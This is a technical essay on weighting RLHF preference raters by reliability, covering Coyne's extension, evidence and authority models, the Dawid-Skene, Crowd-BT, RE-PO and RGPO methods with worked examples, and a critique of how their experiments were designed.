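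Liu, Wang and colleagues propose measuring raters' consistency as an alternative to expert review, and show that it can require fewer checks. Unusual taste doesn't lower a rater's score, because each rater is compared only with themselves. But a rater who always picks the longer response without reading either one also gets a perfect score.

Reputation scores on freelance markets usually measure buyer approval. On Mechanical Turk, buyers accept or reject each piece of work, and later buyers can limit their tasks to workers with a high acceptance rate. The rate depends on how closely earlier buyers checked the work, so a worker whose buyers accepted everything unread has a perfect record.

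### Why the raters' judgments count

The right standard depends on why a developer asks people for feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons.

In the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. Good raters answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. In the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, either a fact, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. In the authority model, the raters' judgments count because of who the raters are. A random or representative group decides on the public's behalf, like a "mini-legislature", and its decisions give the designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree.

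Coyne classifies OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project as extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences". They selected raters by agreement, with a soft cutoff at 75%, which fits that aim. Coyne's main example of evidence is Anthropic's project from the same year. Its researchers didn't filter on agreement and let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They hoped diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking.

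The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their workers is well below OpenAI's cutoff, although the two companies used different comparisons. That is a poor result if the workers were supposed to apply the researchers' judgment to more cases. It is harder to interpret if they were supposed to supply independent evidence, because the workers may have been right in some of the disagreements.

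Neither OpenAI's project nor Anthropic's followed one approach throughout. OpenAI also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognize, which makes sense only if candidates might know things the researchers didn't. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers in a Slack channel, which made the workers' judgments less independent.

Reputation weighting is easiest to justify under the extension model, where the score estimates how well a rater predicts the designers' answers. A rater who predicts them badly is doing the job badly, even if the designers are wrong. When raters supply evidence about facts, the score should estimate how often they are right. A developer then has good reason to trust a pharmacist with a strong record over a stranger on a question about dosage.

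If raters' opinions are evidence of what a community thinks, none of them is right or wrong, and Coyne advises against both gold answers and agreement checks. A survey of 1,000 people doesn't become more accurate when the pollster gives less weight to people with unusual opinions. The pollster can still exclude people who answered without reading the questions and use poststratification to correct the mix of groups.

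Under the authority model, a rater's record does not seem relevant to how much their judgment should count, just as citizens keep a full vote however often they have backed the losing side. Coyne argues that selecting people for agreement with the designers removes the independence on which those people's authority rests. A score based on agreement with peers is no better, because representatives of a divided public should disagree. A platform may still check that each account belongs to one real person who reads the questions, since this determines who may vote without changing how much each vote counts.

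Competence arguably matters in politics too. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of representatives to a jury, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. The comparison gives some support to screening raters, but not to giving those who remain unequal votes, since a court dismisses unfit jurors and counts the others' votes equally.

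A more basic objection is that people who are hired, paid and instructed by a company can't have authority over it. Coyne answers that organizations can create bodies that operate independently, as governments do with some agencies. The company would have to accept decisions it disliked. If it weighted raters by their agreement with its own staff and presented the result as the public's choice, it would seem to share responsibility for the model while keeping control. Coyne calls such a mismatch between description and practice misattribution.

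Coyne recommends using different models for different questions: extension for a chatbot's tone, evidence for facts and for community standards of offensiveness, and authority for whether it should take sides on political controversies. Using a single reputation score for a rater across all these questions would be inappropriate for at least some of them. The mathematics below assumes that each question has a right answer, determined either by facts about the world or by the designers.

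### The best weight when accuracy is known

Suppose that several raters answer the same two-way question, their errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush, who showed how to combine the votes so that the outcome is right as often as possible. A rater who is right with probability p should get this weight:

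weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the larger total.

| Accuracy | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.85 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. A rater who is right only 30% of the time has a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

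Take one rater who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time. In a simple majority vote, the group is right in three situations:

| Who is right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 |
| The best rater and exactly one other | 0.9 × (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.432 |
| Only the two weaker raters | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 |
| Total | 0.792 |

A majority vote is right 79% of the time, while the best rater alone is right 90% of the time. With log-odds weights, the best rater's vote counts for 2.20 and the other two count for a combined 0.81. The other two can therefore never outvote the best rater, and the group is right 90% of the time.

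To see why this is correct, suppose the best rater votes for A and the other two vote for B. If A is right, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is right, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The votes are four times as likely if A is right, so the chance that A is right is 80%. The weights are the logarithms of the raters' odds because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds.

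If each vote were weighted by the rater's accuracy instead of its log-odds, the two weaker raters would together outweigh the stronger one by 1.2 to 0.9, and the group would again be right 79% of the time. With log-odds weights, six raters with 60% accuracy can still outvote the one with 90% if they all disagree with that rater. If votes counted equally, it would take a group of about 40 raters with 60% accuracy to be as accurate as that one rater.

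In practice, developers have to estimate each rater's accuracy, and small samples can produce absurd weights. A rater who answers ten out of ten gold questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyze a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which can't exceed 0.5. They also consider a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior guess about each rater's accuracy. If that guess treats every accuracy as equally likely, the approach amounts to adding one imaginary right answer and one wrong one to each record, so the rater with ten out of ten gets a weight of ln(11/1), or 2.40.

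Even a good record leaves a rater's true accuracy very uncertain. If a rater gets 18 of 20 gold questions right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, so the best weight could range from about 0.8 to 3.5.

### Estimating answers and accuracies together

Developers can estimate accuracy without any gold questions. In the example above, the best rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. If the three err independently and are better than chance, these three figures are enough to find everyone's accuracy. For the best rater, where p is accuracy and a is the rate of agreement between two raters:

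(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1) × (2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1) = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and p₁ is 90%. *Crowd-PrefRL* uses a related method that ranks raters by how their votes vary together.

The best-known method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979). *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* describes how to estimate, without knowing the true answers, how often the people who compile patients' records make errors. The method, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating the answers from the raters' accuracies and the accuracies from the answers until neither changes.

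Here is a small case in which five raters each judge the same six comparisons:

| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | B | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | B | B |
| 5 | A | A | B | A | B | A |
| 6 | A | A | B | B | B | B |

The calculation is shorter if each rater has a single accuracy and A and B are equally likely beforehand. It then goes as follows:

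1. Take the majority's answers as a first guess.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of those answers they match. Raters 1 and 2 match five out of six (83%), and the others match four (67%).
3. Use these accuracies to calculate how likely each answer is. On comparison 6, raters 1 and 2 have odds of 5 to 1 each, or 25 to 1 together in favor of A. The other three have odds of 2 to 1 each, or 8 to 1 together in favor of B. The odds for A are 25 to 8, so its probability is 76%, although it lost the vote.
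4. Estimate the accuracies again, this time giving partial credit. For comparison 6, raters 1 and 2 now get 0.76 of a right answer each, and the others get 0.24.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

| | First guess | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of raters 1 and 2 | 83% | 93% | 99% |
| Accuracy of rater 3 | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Accuracy of rater 4 | 67% | 53% | 50% |
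| Accuracy of rater 5 | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Probability that A is right on comparison 6 | 0% | 76% | 99% |

The estimates end at 100% for raters 1 and 2, who always agree with each other, and 50% for the rest. Those two raters' answers now decide every comparison, including comparison 6, where the majority disagreed with them. Six comparisons are far too few to show that any rater is perfect, but the calculation produces no warning of this.

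Dawid and Skene's full version gives each rater a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, instead of a single accuracy. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference data with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. Each rater's table has nine entries, such as the probability of declaring a tie when A is truly better. The table can distinguish a rater who overuses ties from one who confuses good responses with bad ones. Averaging the three entries for correct labels gives a single reliability score. A rater who recognizes 80% of true A's, 70% of true B's and 60% of true ties scores 0.70, while a rater who always declares a tie scores 0.33.

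Each round of Dawid and Skene's procedure makes the observed ratings at least as probable as before, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. The result therefore depends on the starting point. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) uses a different calculation to estimate the raters' error rates, starts the procedure from those estimates, and reports better results than from random starting points.

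### Crowd-BT: reliability in comparisons

Dawid and Skene's method treats each comparison as a separate question. It makes no use of the fact that a response that beat one strong competitor will probably beat a weak one. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added rater reliability to the Bradley-Terry formula, which does use this information. In their method, Crowd-BT, each rater has a parameter η (eta), the probability that they report the true preference instead of its opposite:

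P(rater prefers A to B) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

The probabilities on the right come from the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. In the example of the dead links, response A had a 23% chance of winning, and a vote for A pushed the scores with a strength of 0.77. With Crowd-BT, the push depends on who voted:

| η | Type of rater | Chance of a vote for A | Effect of a vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|
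| 1 | Always reports the true preference | 23% | 0.77 toward A |
| 0.8 | Reverses one preference in five | 34% | 0.31 toward A |
| 0.5 | Guesses | 50% | None |
| 0 | Always reports the opposite | 77% | 0.23 toward B |

Someone with an η of 0 has misunderstood the task or is sabotaging it, and Crowd-BT recovers useful information by reversing their votes.

Crowd-BT reduces an imperfect rater's influence most when their vote contradicts the current scores. A rater with an η of 0.8 has 41% of the normal effect on the scores when voting for A, the unexpected choice, but 70% when voting for B. A fixed reputation multiplier would reduce both votes by the same proportion. Crowd-BT's approach makes sense when the unexpected vote is a slip, but it also discounts dissenters who are right.

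Chen and colleagues alternate between estimating the responses' scores and the raters' reliabilities, much as Dawid and Skene do. They start by assuming that every rater is perfectly reliable, which works if the average rater does better than guessing. If not, they recommend starting from each rater's results on a few gold comparisons. To keep a response that wins all its comparisons from getting an infinite score, they add an imaginary opponent that every response beats once and loses to once.

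They also suggest that developers without experts can make their own gold comparisons by choosing pairs that more than ten people have rated and at least 90% agree on. This brings back the problem of errors that most raters share. If nine out of ten raters never click on links, a response with dead links can become the gold answer.

Developers can also use the estimates to choose which pairs to have rated next. Pairs with well-established answers are good for testing raters, but new ratings are most useful on uncertain pairs. By balancing these two goals, Chen and colleagues reached 90% of the best accuracy on real data at 3% of the full labeling cost.

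Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, point out that Crowd-BT can't detect a systematic habit, such as favoring the item on the left. It gives a rater with such a habit an η near 0.5, as if they were guessing, and loses whatever information their votes contain. Their model estimates how strongly each rater reacts to irrelevant features like screen position and corrects for it, but someone has to list those features first. Screen position is easy to classify as irrelevant, but length is harder because some raters prefer long answers for good reasons.

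*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) still uses Crowd-BT as a baseline, along with newer methods that estimate each rater's precision. In the Bradley-Terry version of these methods, precision multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores. A rater with low precision therefore makes most of their mistakes on close pairs, whereas η in Crowd-BT makes a reversal equally likely on every pair. At a score gap of 1.2, the better response wins about 65% of the time with either a precision of 0.5 or an η of 0.8. At a gap of 4, it wins 88% of the time with that precision and 79% with that η. Precision is probably more realistic for honest raters, while η is better for catching raters who reverse their answers.

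### What these methods assume

These methods all assume that each comparison has one true answer. Huang and colleagues write that their "latent true preference" is only a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose an objectively correct answer, but their formulas treat every departure from it as a rater's error. Chhan and colleagues assume that most of the crowd share one idea of good behavior, and they look for minorities with a different one. A later section covers what happens to those minorities when a method assumes a single truth.

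The second assumption is that raters' errors are independent for a given true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model, and describes the model as a simplified version of reality that has proved very useful. If two raters with 90% accuracy answer independently and agree, the odds that they are right are 81 to 1. If one copied the other, the odds are only 9 to 1, but the formula still gives 81 to 1.

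In the table of six comparisons, raters 1 and 2 may be the only careful people in the group, or they may both be pasting every comparison into the same chatbot. The votes and the estimates of 100% would be the same either way. In the second case, Dawid and Skene's method would let the chatbot's choices determine every result, including on comparison 6, where the three other votes went the other way.

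Raters' errors also aren't independent, because raters tend to make mistakes on the same hard comparisons. The scores also seem to unfairly penalize raters who happen to get ambiguous comparisons, although Huang and colleagues say that their scores don't. When the estimated answer is close to 50–50, a rater gets about half credit for either choice, while an equally careful rater with easy comparisons gets nearly full credit.

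The third assumption is that raters are, on balance, better than chance. In the three-rater example, accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same rates of agreement as 90%, 60% and 60%. The ratings alone can't show which set is right, so the developer has to assume that the crowd isn't mostly wrong. Guessers are less of a problem, because their ratings favor neither right nor wrong answers. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most of the crowd are spammers and majority voting fails, yet Dawid and Skene's method still finds the right answers.

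Finally, each person must give enough ratings for their accuracy to be estimated. With data like Anthropic's from 2022, a developer could estimate the accuracy of the 20 or so most prolific workers well, but would know much less about most of the others. Scoring each subject separately leaves even fewer ratings per score, but a single score can be badly wrong. A rater who is right 90% of the time about code and 60% about medicine would average 75% on an even mix, for a weight of 1.10. That is half the weight their accuracy on code justifies and nearly three times the weight justified on medicine.

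The ratings must also overlap. Dawid and Skene's method estimates raters' reliability by comparing their answers to the same questions, and Crowd-BT needs the same responses to appear in several comparisons. In preference datasets, each pair of responses often has only one rating, and each response appears in only one pair. Neither method can then estimate anyone's reliability from the ratings alone. A developer has to add gold questions, pay for repeated ratings, or use a reward model to connect similar comparisons.

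## Experiments that weight raters by reliability

Most preference datasets have only one rating per pair, so scoring raters requires a way to connect ratings of different pairs. The language model being trained can provide one, because it learns from everyone's ratings and can then predict what people would choose on a new pair. Two recent methods use rater reliability in this training. RE-PO estimates reliability from the model's predictions, while RGPO compares raters who judged the same pairs. Both raised test scores, but it isn't clear that the gains came from knowing who gave each rating.

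### How RE-PO scores a rater

RE-PO, short for Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization, is the method of Cao and colleagues. It uses Crowd-BT's formula, with a reliability η for each rater, but gets its predictions from the language model instead of a list of scores. For every label, RE-PO calculates a confidence w that the label is right. This depends on η and on p, the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's choice:

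w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The term pη covers the case where the chosen response is truly better and the rater reported this correctly. The other term covers the case where the rejected response is better and the rater got it backwards. Training then minimizes this loss for each comparison:

loss = −w × ln(p) − (1 − w) × ln(1 − p)

When w is 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss. When w is lower, part of the push goes toward the response that the rater rejected. Finally, the rater's reliability becomes the average confidence in their labels:

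new η = sum of w over the rater's labels / number of labels

Suppose that a rater with a reliability of 0.90 has given three labels, and that the last is the vote for the dead links, to which the model gave a 23% chance:

| Model's probability for the rater's choice (p) | Confidence in the label (w) |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.88 |

The rater's reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.88. In practice, RE-PO updates it after each small batch of training data and moves it only a tenth of the way to the new value, so it would fall to 0.898. The vote for the dead links pushes the scores with a strength of w − p, which is 0.50 here and would be 0.77 in ordinary training. The same vote from a rater with a reliability of 0.60 would have a confidence of 0.31 and a strength of 0.08.

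DPO compares the model with its starting version, so at the start of training p is 50% for every pair and w equals η. As training goes on, a rater's estimated reliability rises when their choices match what the model has learned to predict from the other raters' choices. This still rewards agreement with peers, although no two raters have to judge the same pair, and it can't expose shared errors either.

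Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to each rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities match the true preferences exactly. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. They also simulated raters by copying a dataset and adding random errors to some copies, using GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the real ones. Random errors are the easy case, though, because the model doesn't learn a false pattern from them.

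### RE-PO with and without rater identities

The most relevant test uses MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters, so RE-PO could estimate a separate reliability for each. Cao and colleagues trained two small models on it and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The researchers then repeated the test with a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp:

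| Model | Training | Win rate, usual judge | Win rate, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 36.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO with RE-PO | 41.1% | 40.4% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO with RE-PO | 31.8% | 32.9% |

Most raters ended up with a reliability near 1, but some scored much lower. This group remained whether every rater started at 0.80 or 0.99, so the starting value alone doesn't explain the low scores. Cao and colleagues didn't check independently whether these raters had worked carelessly.

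The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points comes from its main experiments, which used two other datasets, both built from UltraFeedback prompts. Neither records who or what produced each label, and Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one "virtual annotator". With a single η for the whole dataset, RE-PO can't give one rater more weight than another. It can only reduce the weight of labels that the model gives a low probability. In one example, the prompt asked for only a category number, but the response labeled as better gave the number and then went on to unrelated problems. RE-PO's confidence in that label, which looks suspicious whoever produced it, was 0.037.

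In these single-rater experiments, across two models and four training methods (DPO and three related ones), RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.3 to 7.0 points, with an average of 3.4. The gains with identified raters were similar, at 3.0 and 4.4 points. Because the datasets differ, the similarity doesn't prove that rater identities are useless. On MultiPref, Cao and colleagues compared RE-PO only with plain DPO. Also running RE-PO with one shared reliability for all 227 raters would have shown how much the separate scores add.

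The 7-point gain also depends heavily on two settings, the starting reliability and the update step. It came from training Mistral-7B with these set to 0.9 and 0.1. With other values of either setting, the gain in length-controlled win rate was 1.6 to 4.9 points, and with much slower updates the raw win rate was lower than plain DPO's. The researchers used the best-performing settings in their main experiments and reported the results on the same benchmark, which tends to exaggerate gains.

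### RGPO: new labels and a consensus weight

Huang and colleagues presented their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. RGPO needs several ratings per pair. It runs the three-label version of Dawid and Skene's procedure from the previous section, then drops the pairs whose most probable label is a tie and trains on the rest.

It then gives each remaining pair a weight based on how strongly the reliable raters agreed. Leaving out raters who declared a tie, it calculates P, the reliability-weighted share of votes for one response, and from that the weight:

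H = −P × log₂(P) − (1 − P) × log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ × (tanh(1 − H) + 1)

The entropy H is 0 when the raters are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split. The tanh function compresses the result, so an evenly split pair has a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88.

Suppose four raters have reliabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and three of them choose A. If the least reliable rater dissents, P is 2.1/2.6, or 81%, and the weight is 0.64. If the most reliable rater dissents, P is 69% and the weight is 0.55. With equal reliabilities, the weight would be 0.59. So the raters' records make little difference to the weight, and reputation works mainly through the labels in the first step.

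Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref's 10,461 pairs and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, using only the ratings of helpfulness. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries on which a model competes with an early version of GPT-4. For AlpacaEval 2, the table gives length-controlled win rates:

| Model and data | Benchmark | Before training | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
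|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.28% | 35.55% | 38.30% |
| Llama, MultiPref | Arena-Hard | 36.90% | 43.70% | 46.60% |
| Qwen, MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.12% | 50.82% | 51.95% |
| Qwen, MultiPref | Arena-Hard | 74.40% | 78.20% | 77.10% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.28% | 28.78% | 31.82% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | Arena-Hard | 36.90% | 35.00% | 36.70% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.12% | 44.34% | 46.42% |
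| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | Arena-Hard | 74.40% | 74.80% | 76.90% |

RGPO beat plain DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 1 to 3 points. On HelpSteer2, plain DPO left Llama worse than before training on both benchmarks, and part of RGPO's benefit was limiting that damage. The largest gain came with another training method, SimPO, where Qwen's length-controlled win rate on MultiPref rose from 73.09% to 80.05%.

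To find out which step matters, Huang and colleagues removed each in turn for Llama on MultiPref:

| New labels | Consensus weight | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| No | Yes | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Yes | No | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Yes | Yes | 38.30% | 46.60% |

The new labels account for most of the improvement. The consensus weight adds almost nothing by itself, and its benefit when combined with the new labels depends on how the researchers scale it. Without the tanh step, the full method scored 35.54% on AlpacaEval 2, the same as plain DPO. When they varied a constant inside the tanh, the score ranged from 36.07% to 39.08%, a spread as large as the method's whole gain.

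### The disputed pairs that RGPO drops

In the baseline, where every rater counts equally, 12% of MultiPref pairs end in a tie. With RGPO's estimates, 29% do. On HelpSteer2, the share rises from 12% to 32%. DPO can't learn from ties, so the researchers dropped them from both versions. This left 9,177 MultiPref pairs for plain DPO and 7,424 for RGPO, 19% fewer.

RGPO also shortened each pass through the training data by 19%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to less noise and better-focused training, but the smaller number of pairs is enough to explain it.

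The improvement in test scores could have the same cause. Disputed pairs carry a weak signal, and a model may do better without them even if the developer knows nothing about the raters. Huang and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing the MultiPref ratings that raters had marked "not confident" or "random guess" and training with plain DPO on the rest. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose only to 36.08%, but the Arena-Hard score rose to 45.20%, an increase about half as large as RGPO's.

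The comparison is inconclusive. The filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 ratings (4%), while RGPO dropped 19% of the pairs that the baseline used. Self-reported confidence is also a poor guide to which pairs are disputed. MultiPref's raters said they were fairly or absolutely confident in 96% of their ratings, yet Zhang and colleagues counted diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs. A fairer test would drop the same number of pairs as RGPO, choosing those with the closest unweighted votes.

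HelpSteer2 gives another reason for doubt, because it doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in, so "rater 3" can be a different person for each pair, and a position's score isn't any one person's reputation. Reliability scores for the positions ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, and ratings were more generous in some positions than in others. The researchers take these differences as a sign that the positions carry useful information, but concede that using them adds noise. Positions can also differ because of how the dataset's makers ordered the ratings, or because some pairs have more ratings than others. Even so, Llama gained 3.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 with HelpSteer2, slightly more than the 2.8 points it gained with MultiPref, which has real rater identities.

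### Scores based on a few ratings

On MultiPref, RGPO's reliability scores averaged 0.646, and most were between 0.5 and 0.8. Some raters scored below 0.4, close to the 0.33 that someone would get by always declaring a tie. Huang and colleagues found that most of these raters had judged very few comparisons, so their low scores reflected a lack of data more than poor reliability.

MultiPref has an average of 184 ratings per person, but some people did only a few. Each person's score is the average of three estimates, one for each true label, so each estimate uses only part of that person's ratings. If a rater has judged ten comparisons and three of them count as true ties, changing one vote on those three changes the overall score by 0.11. Someone who never declares a tie can't score above 0.67, even with the right answer on every other pair.

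RE-PO errs in the other direction. Every rater's score starts at 0.9 and moves a tenth of the way toward the average for each new batch, so after five updates more than half of the score still comes from the starting value. A careless newcomer keeps a good score for a while. Because older batches count for less and less, even a long-serving rater's score is only about as precise as a simple average over 19 batches.

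Scores based on few ratings are commonly pulled toward the pool's average. Suppose a rater was right on one comparison out of three, and the pool's average accuracy is 65%. If the average counts as 20 imaginary ratings, 13 of them right, the rater's score is 14/23, or 61%, instead of 33%. After 200 real ratings, the imaginary ones would have little effect. This protects newcomers from an undeserved bad score, but their scores reveal almost nothing about their own accuracy. In a workforce with high turnover, this could be true of most raters.

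### Gold questions for code

Unlike the two methods above, cRLHF checks raters against known answers (Wong and Tan, 2025, *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*). Ten students marked the faulty lines in programs that language models had written. The students didn't know that the first 19 questions were gold questions, which had known answers. Wong and Tan used the results on these questions to determine each student's reliability.

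cRLHF combines the students' marks using the log-odds weights from the previous section. The combined marks give each program a score, which serves directly as the reward in training, without a reward model.

Wong and Tan trained 17 code-writing models this way and measured how often the models' programs passed the tests in the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. The average gains ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and on how many attempts a model had. With one attempt per problem, 8 of the 17 models improved on HumanEval. Wong and Tan call the improvements significant, but they compared each trained model only with the same model before training, not with one trained on the students' unweighted votes, so the experiment can't show whether the weights helped.

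Code is also where developers least need contributor reputation, because they can run tests automatically. The same tests would make code a good place to check whether reliability scores are accurate.

### Simulated raters and reversed preferences

The other experiments use simulated raters and robots. In Chhan and colleagues' Crowd-PrefRL, each simulated rater compares two short clips of a simulated robot moving and usually picks the one with the higher true reward. The raters' error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%. The method records each vote as +1 or −1 and calculates how each pair of raters' votes vary together. It then weights the raters using the leading eigenvector of this covariance matrix, which gives more weight to raters whose votes vary with the rest of the crowd's.

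Chhan and colleagues simulated 300 crowds, 100 each with 7, 11 and 15 raters. The weighted vote had a lower error rate than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by 0 to 4 percentage points. It helped most when the raters differed widely in accuracy, as theory predicts. In a crowd chosen because the weights worked well, a gain of about 4 points led to clearly better robot behavior in three tasks. In a crowd where the two votes were about equally accurate, the weights made little difference. The weights can also reveal a minority of raters with different goals. The method assumes that raters make independent errors, as the simulated raters did. It also requires every rater to judge every pair, which would be very expensive for a language model's training data.

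Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further by allowing negative weights. Their method learns a trust value for each rater along with the options' scores. This value multiplies the gap between two options' scores, like the precision in the previous section. When it is negative, a vote counts as evidence for the option the rater rejected.

The main tests used four simulated raters, one of whom always reversed the true preference. No two raters judged the same pair. The method correctly learned a negative trust value for the rater who reversed preferences. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target area, a robot trained with the method did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, while a standard method that trusted all raters equally failed to learn the task. When the unreliable rater chose at random instead, that rater's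 trust value stayed near zero, and an older method that filters out suspicious labels did about as well as the new one for much of the training.

Like the methods in the previous section, this one works only if most raters are honest, because it's impossible to tell from the ratings alone which side has reversed its preferences. Hosseini and colleagues tested this in a walking task with five raters. When two raters reversed their preferences, the robot's reward rose from 65 after 500 comparisons to 945 after 5,000, but when three did, it fell from 36 after 500 comparisons to 14 after 10,000.

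The researchers note that robotics tasks usually have a single agreed goal, whereas users of language models may legitimately want different things. This method cannot distinguish a rater who consistently prefers short answers, when most prefer long ones, from a saboteur. It would count that person's votes in reverse, so each vote for a short answer would make long answers more likely.

### Gains without knowing who the rater is

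Methods without information about raters achieve similar improvements. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison its own reliability weight instead of scoring raters. A label that matches the model's preference keeps a weight of 1. If the model's preference is strongly enough against the label, the weight falls and can reach 0, where training treats the label as reversed.

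The researchers flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in a dataset and trained a language model on the altered dataset. The model's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose, and it was higher than that of plain DPO trained on the original labels. So the method must have done something useful besides undoing the flips. It may have corrected errors already in the original labels, or kept the model from overfitting to comparisons between similarly good responses. RE-PO also assigns lower confidence to labels that conflict with the model's predictions, so part of its advantage over DPO may come from the same effects.

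In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) had a weak language model label pairs of responses and kept only the pairs on which it was highly confident. Training on this subset worked substantially better than training on the full set of human labels. When they weighted comparisons by the weak model's confidence, training on 20% of the human labels gave a better result than plain DPO on all of them.

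There is still a good theoretical reason to want rater identities. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on what a single label can reveal. Suppose that a label is equally likely to be correct or flipped, and that someone knows the true score gap between the two responses. Even the best possible guess about whether the label was flipped is then wrong with this probability:

1 / (1 + exp(gap))

At a gap of 4 this is about 2%, but at a gap of 0.5 it is 38%, which is close to chance. The label on a close pair is almost no help in judging whether it is a mistake, but the rater's work on other pairs might be useful. If the model gives a rater's choice a probability of 45%, RE-PO's confidence in the label is 0.88 for a rater with a reliability of 0.9 and 0.55 for one with 0.6. So rater scores should help most on close pairs, provided that people who make mistakes on clear pairs also make them on close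 ones. The reported results of these experiments don't separate close pairs from clear ones.

### What a decisive experiment would compare

The evidence that reliability weighting improves language models comes mainly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and AI judges did the scoring. Cao and colleagues used a second judge, which makes their result less likely to depend on the biases of a single judge, but different judges can share a bias, as the commercial models did toward flattery. If reliability weights favor raters whose choices a language model can easily predict, another language model may score the result higher than people would.

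A better experiment would start with a dataset like MultiPref, with real identities and several ratings per pair. It would train the same model with reliability weights and with alternatives that each remove one possible cause of the gain:

| Alternative to reliability weighting | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Count raters equally, but drop as many disputed pairs | The gain comes from discarding hard cases |
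| Use one shared reliability for everyone | The gain comes from doubting surprising labels |
| Keep the reliability scores but shuffle them among raters | Any unequal weights would have helped |

The researchers would also need to score raters on one batch of work and apply the scores to a later batch. RE-PO and RGPO calculate reliability from the same ratings they reweight, so they test whether the scores help clean up a dataset. They don't test whether a rater's past record predicts the quality of their future work, which is the purpose of a reputation. Wong and Tan scored their students beforehand but didn't include an unweighted comparison.

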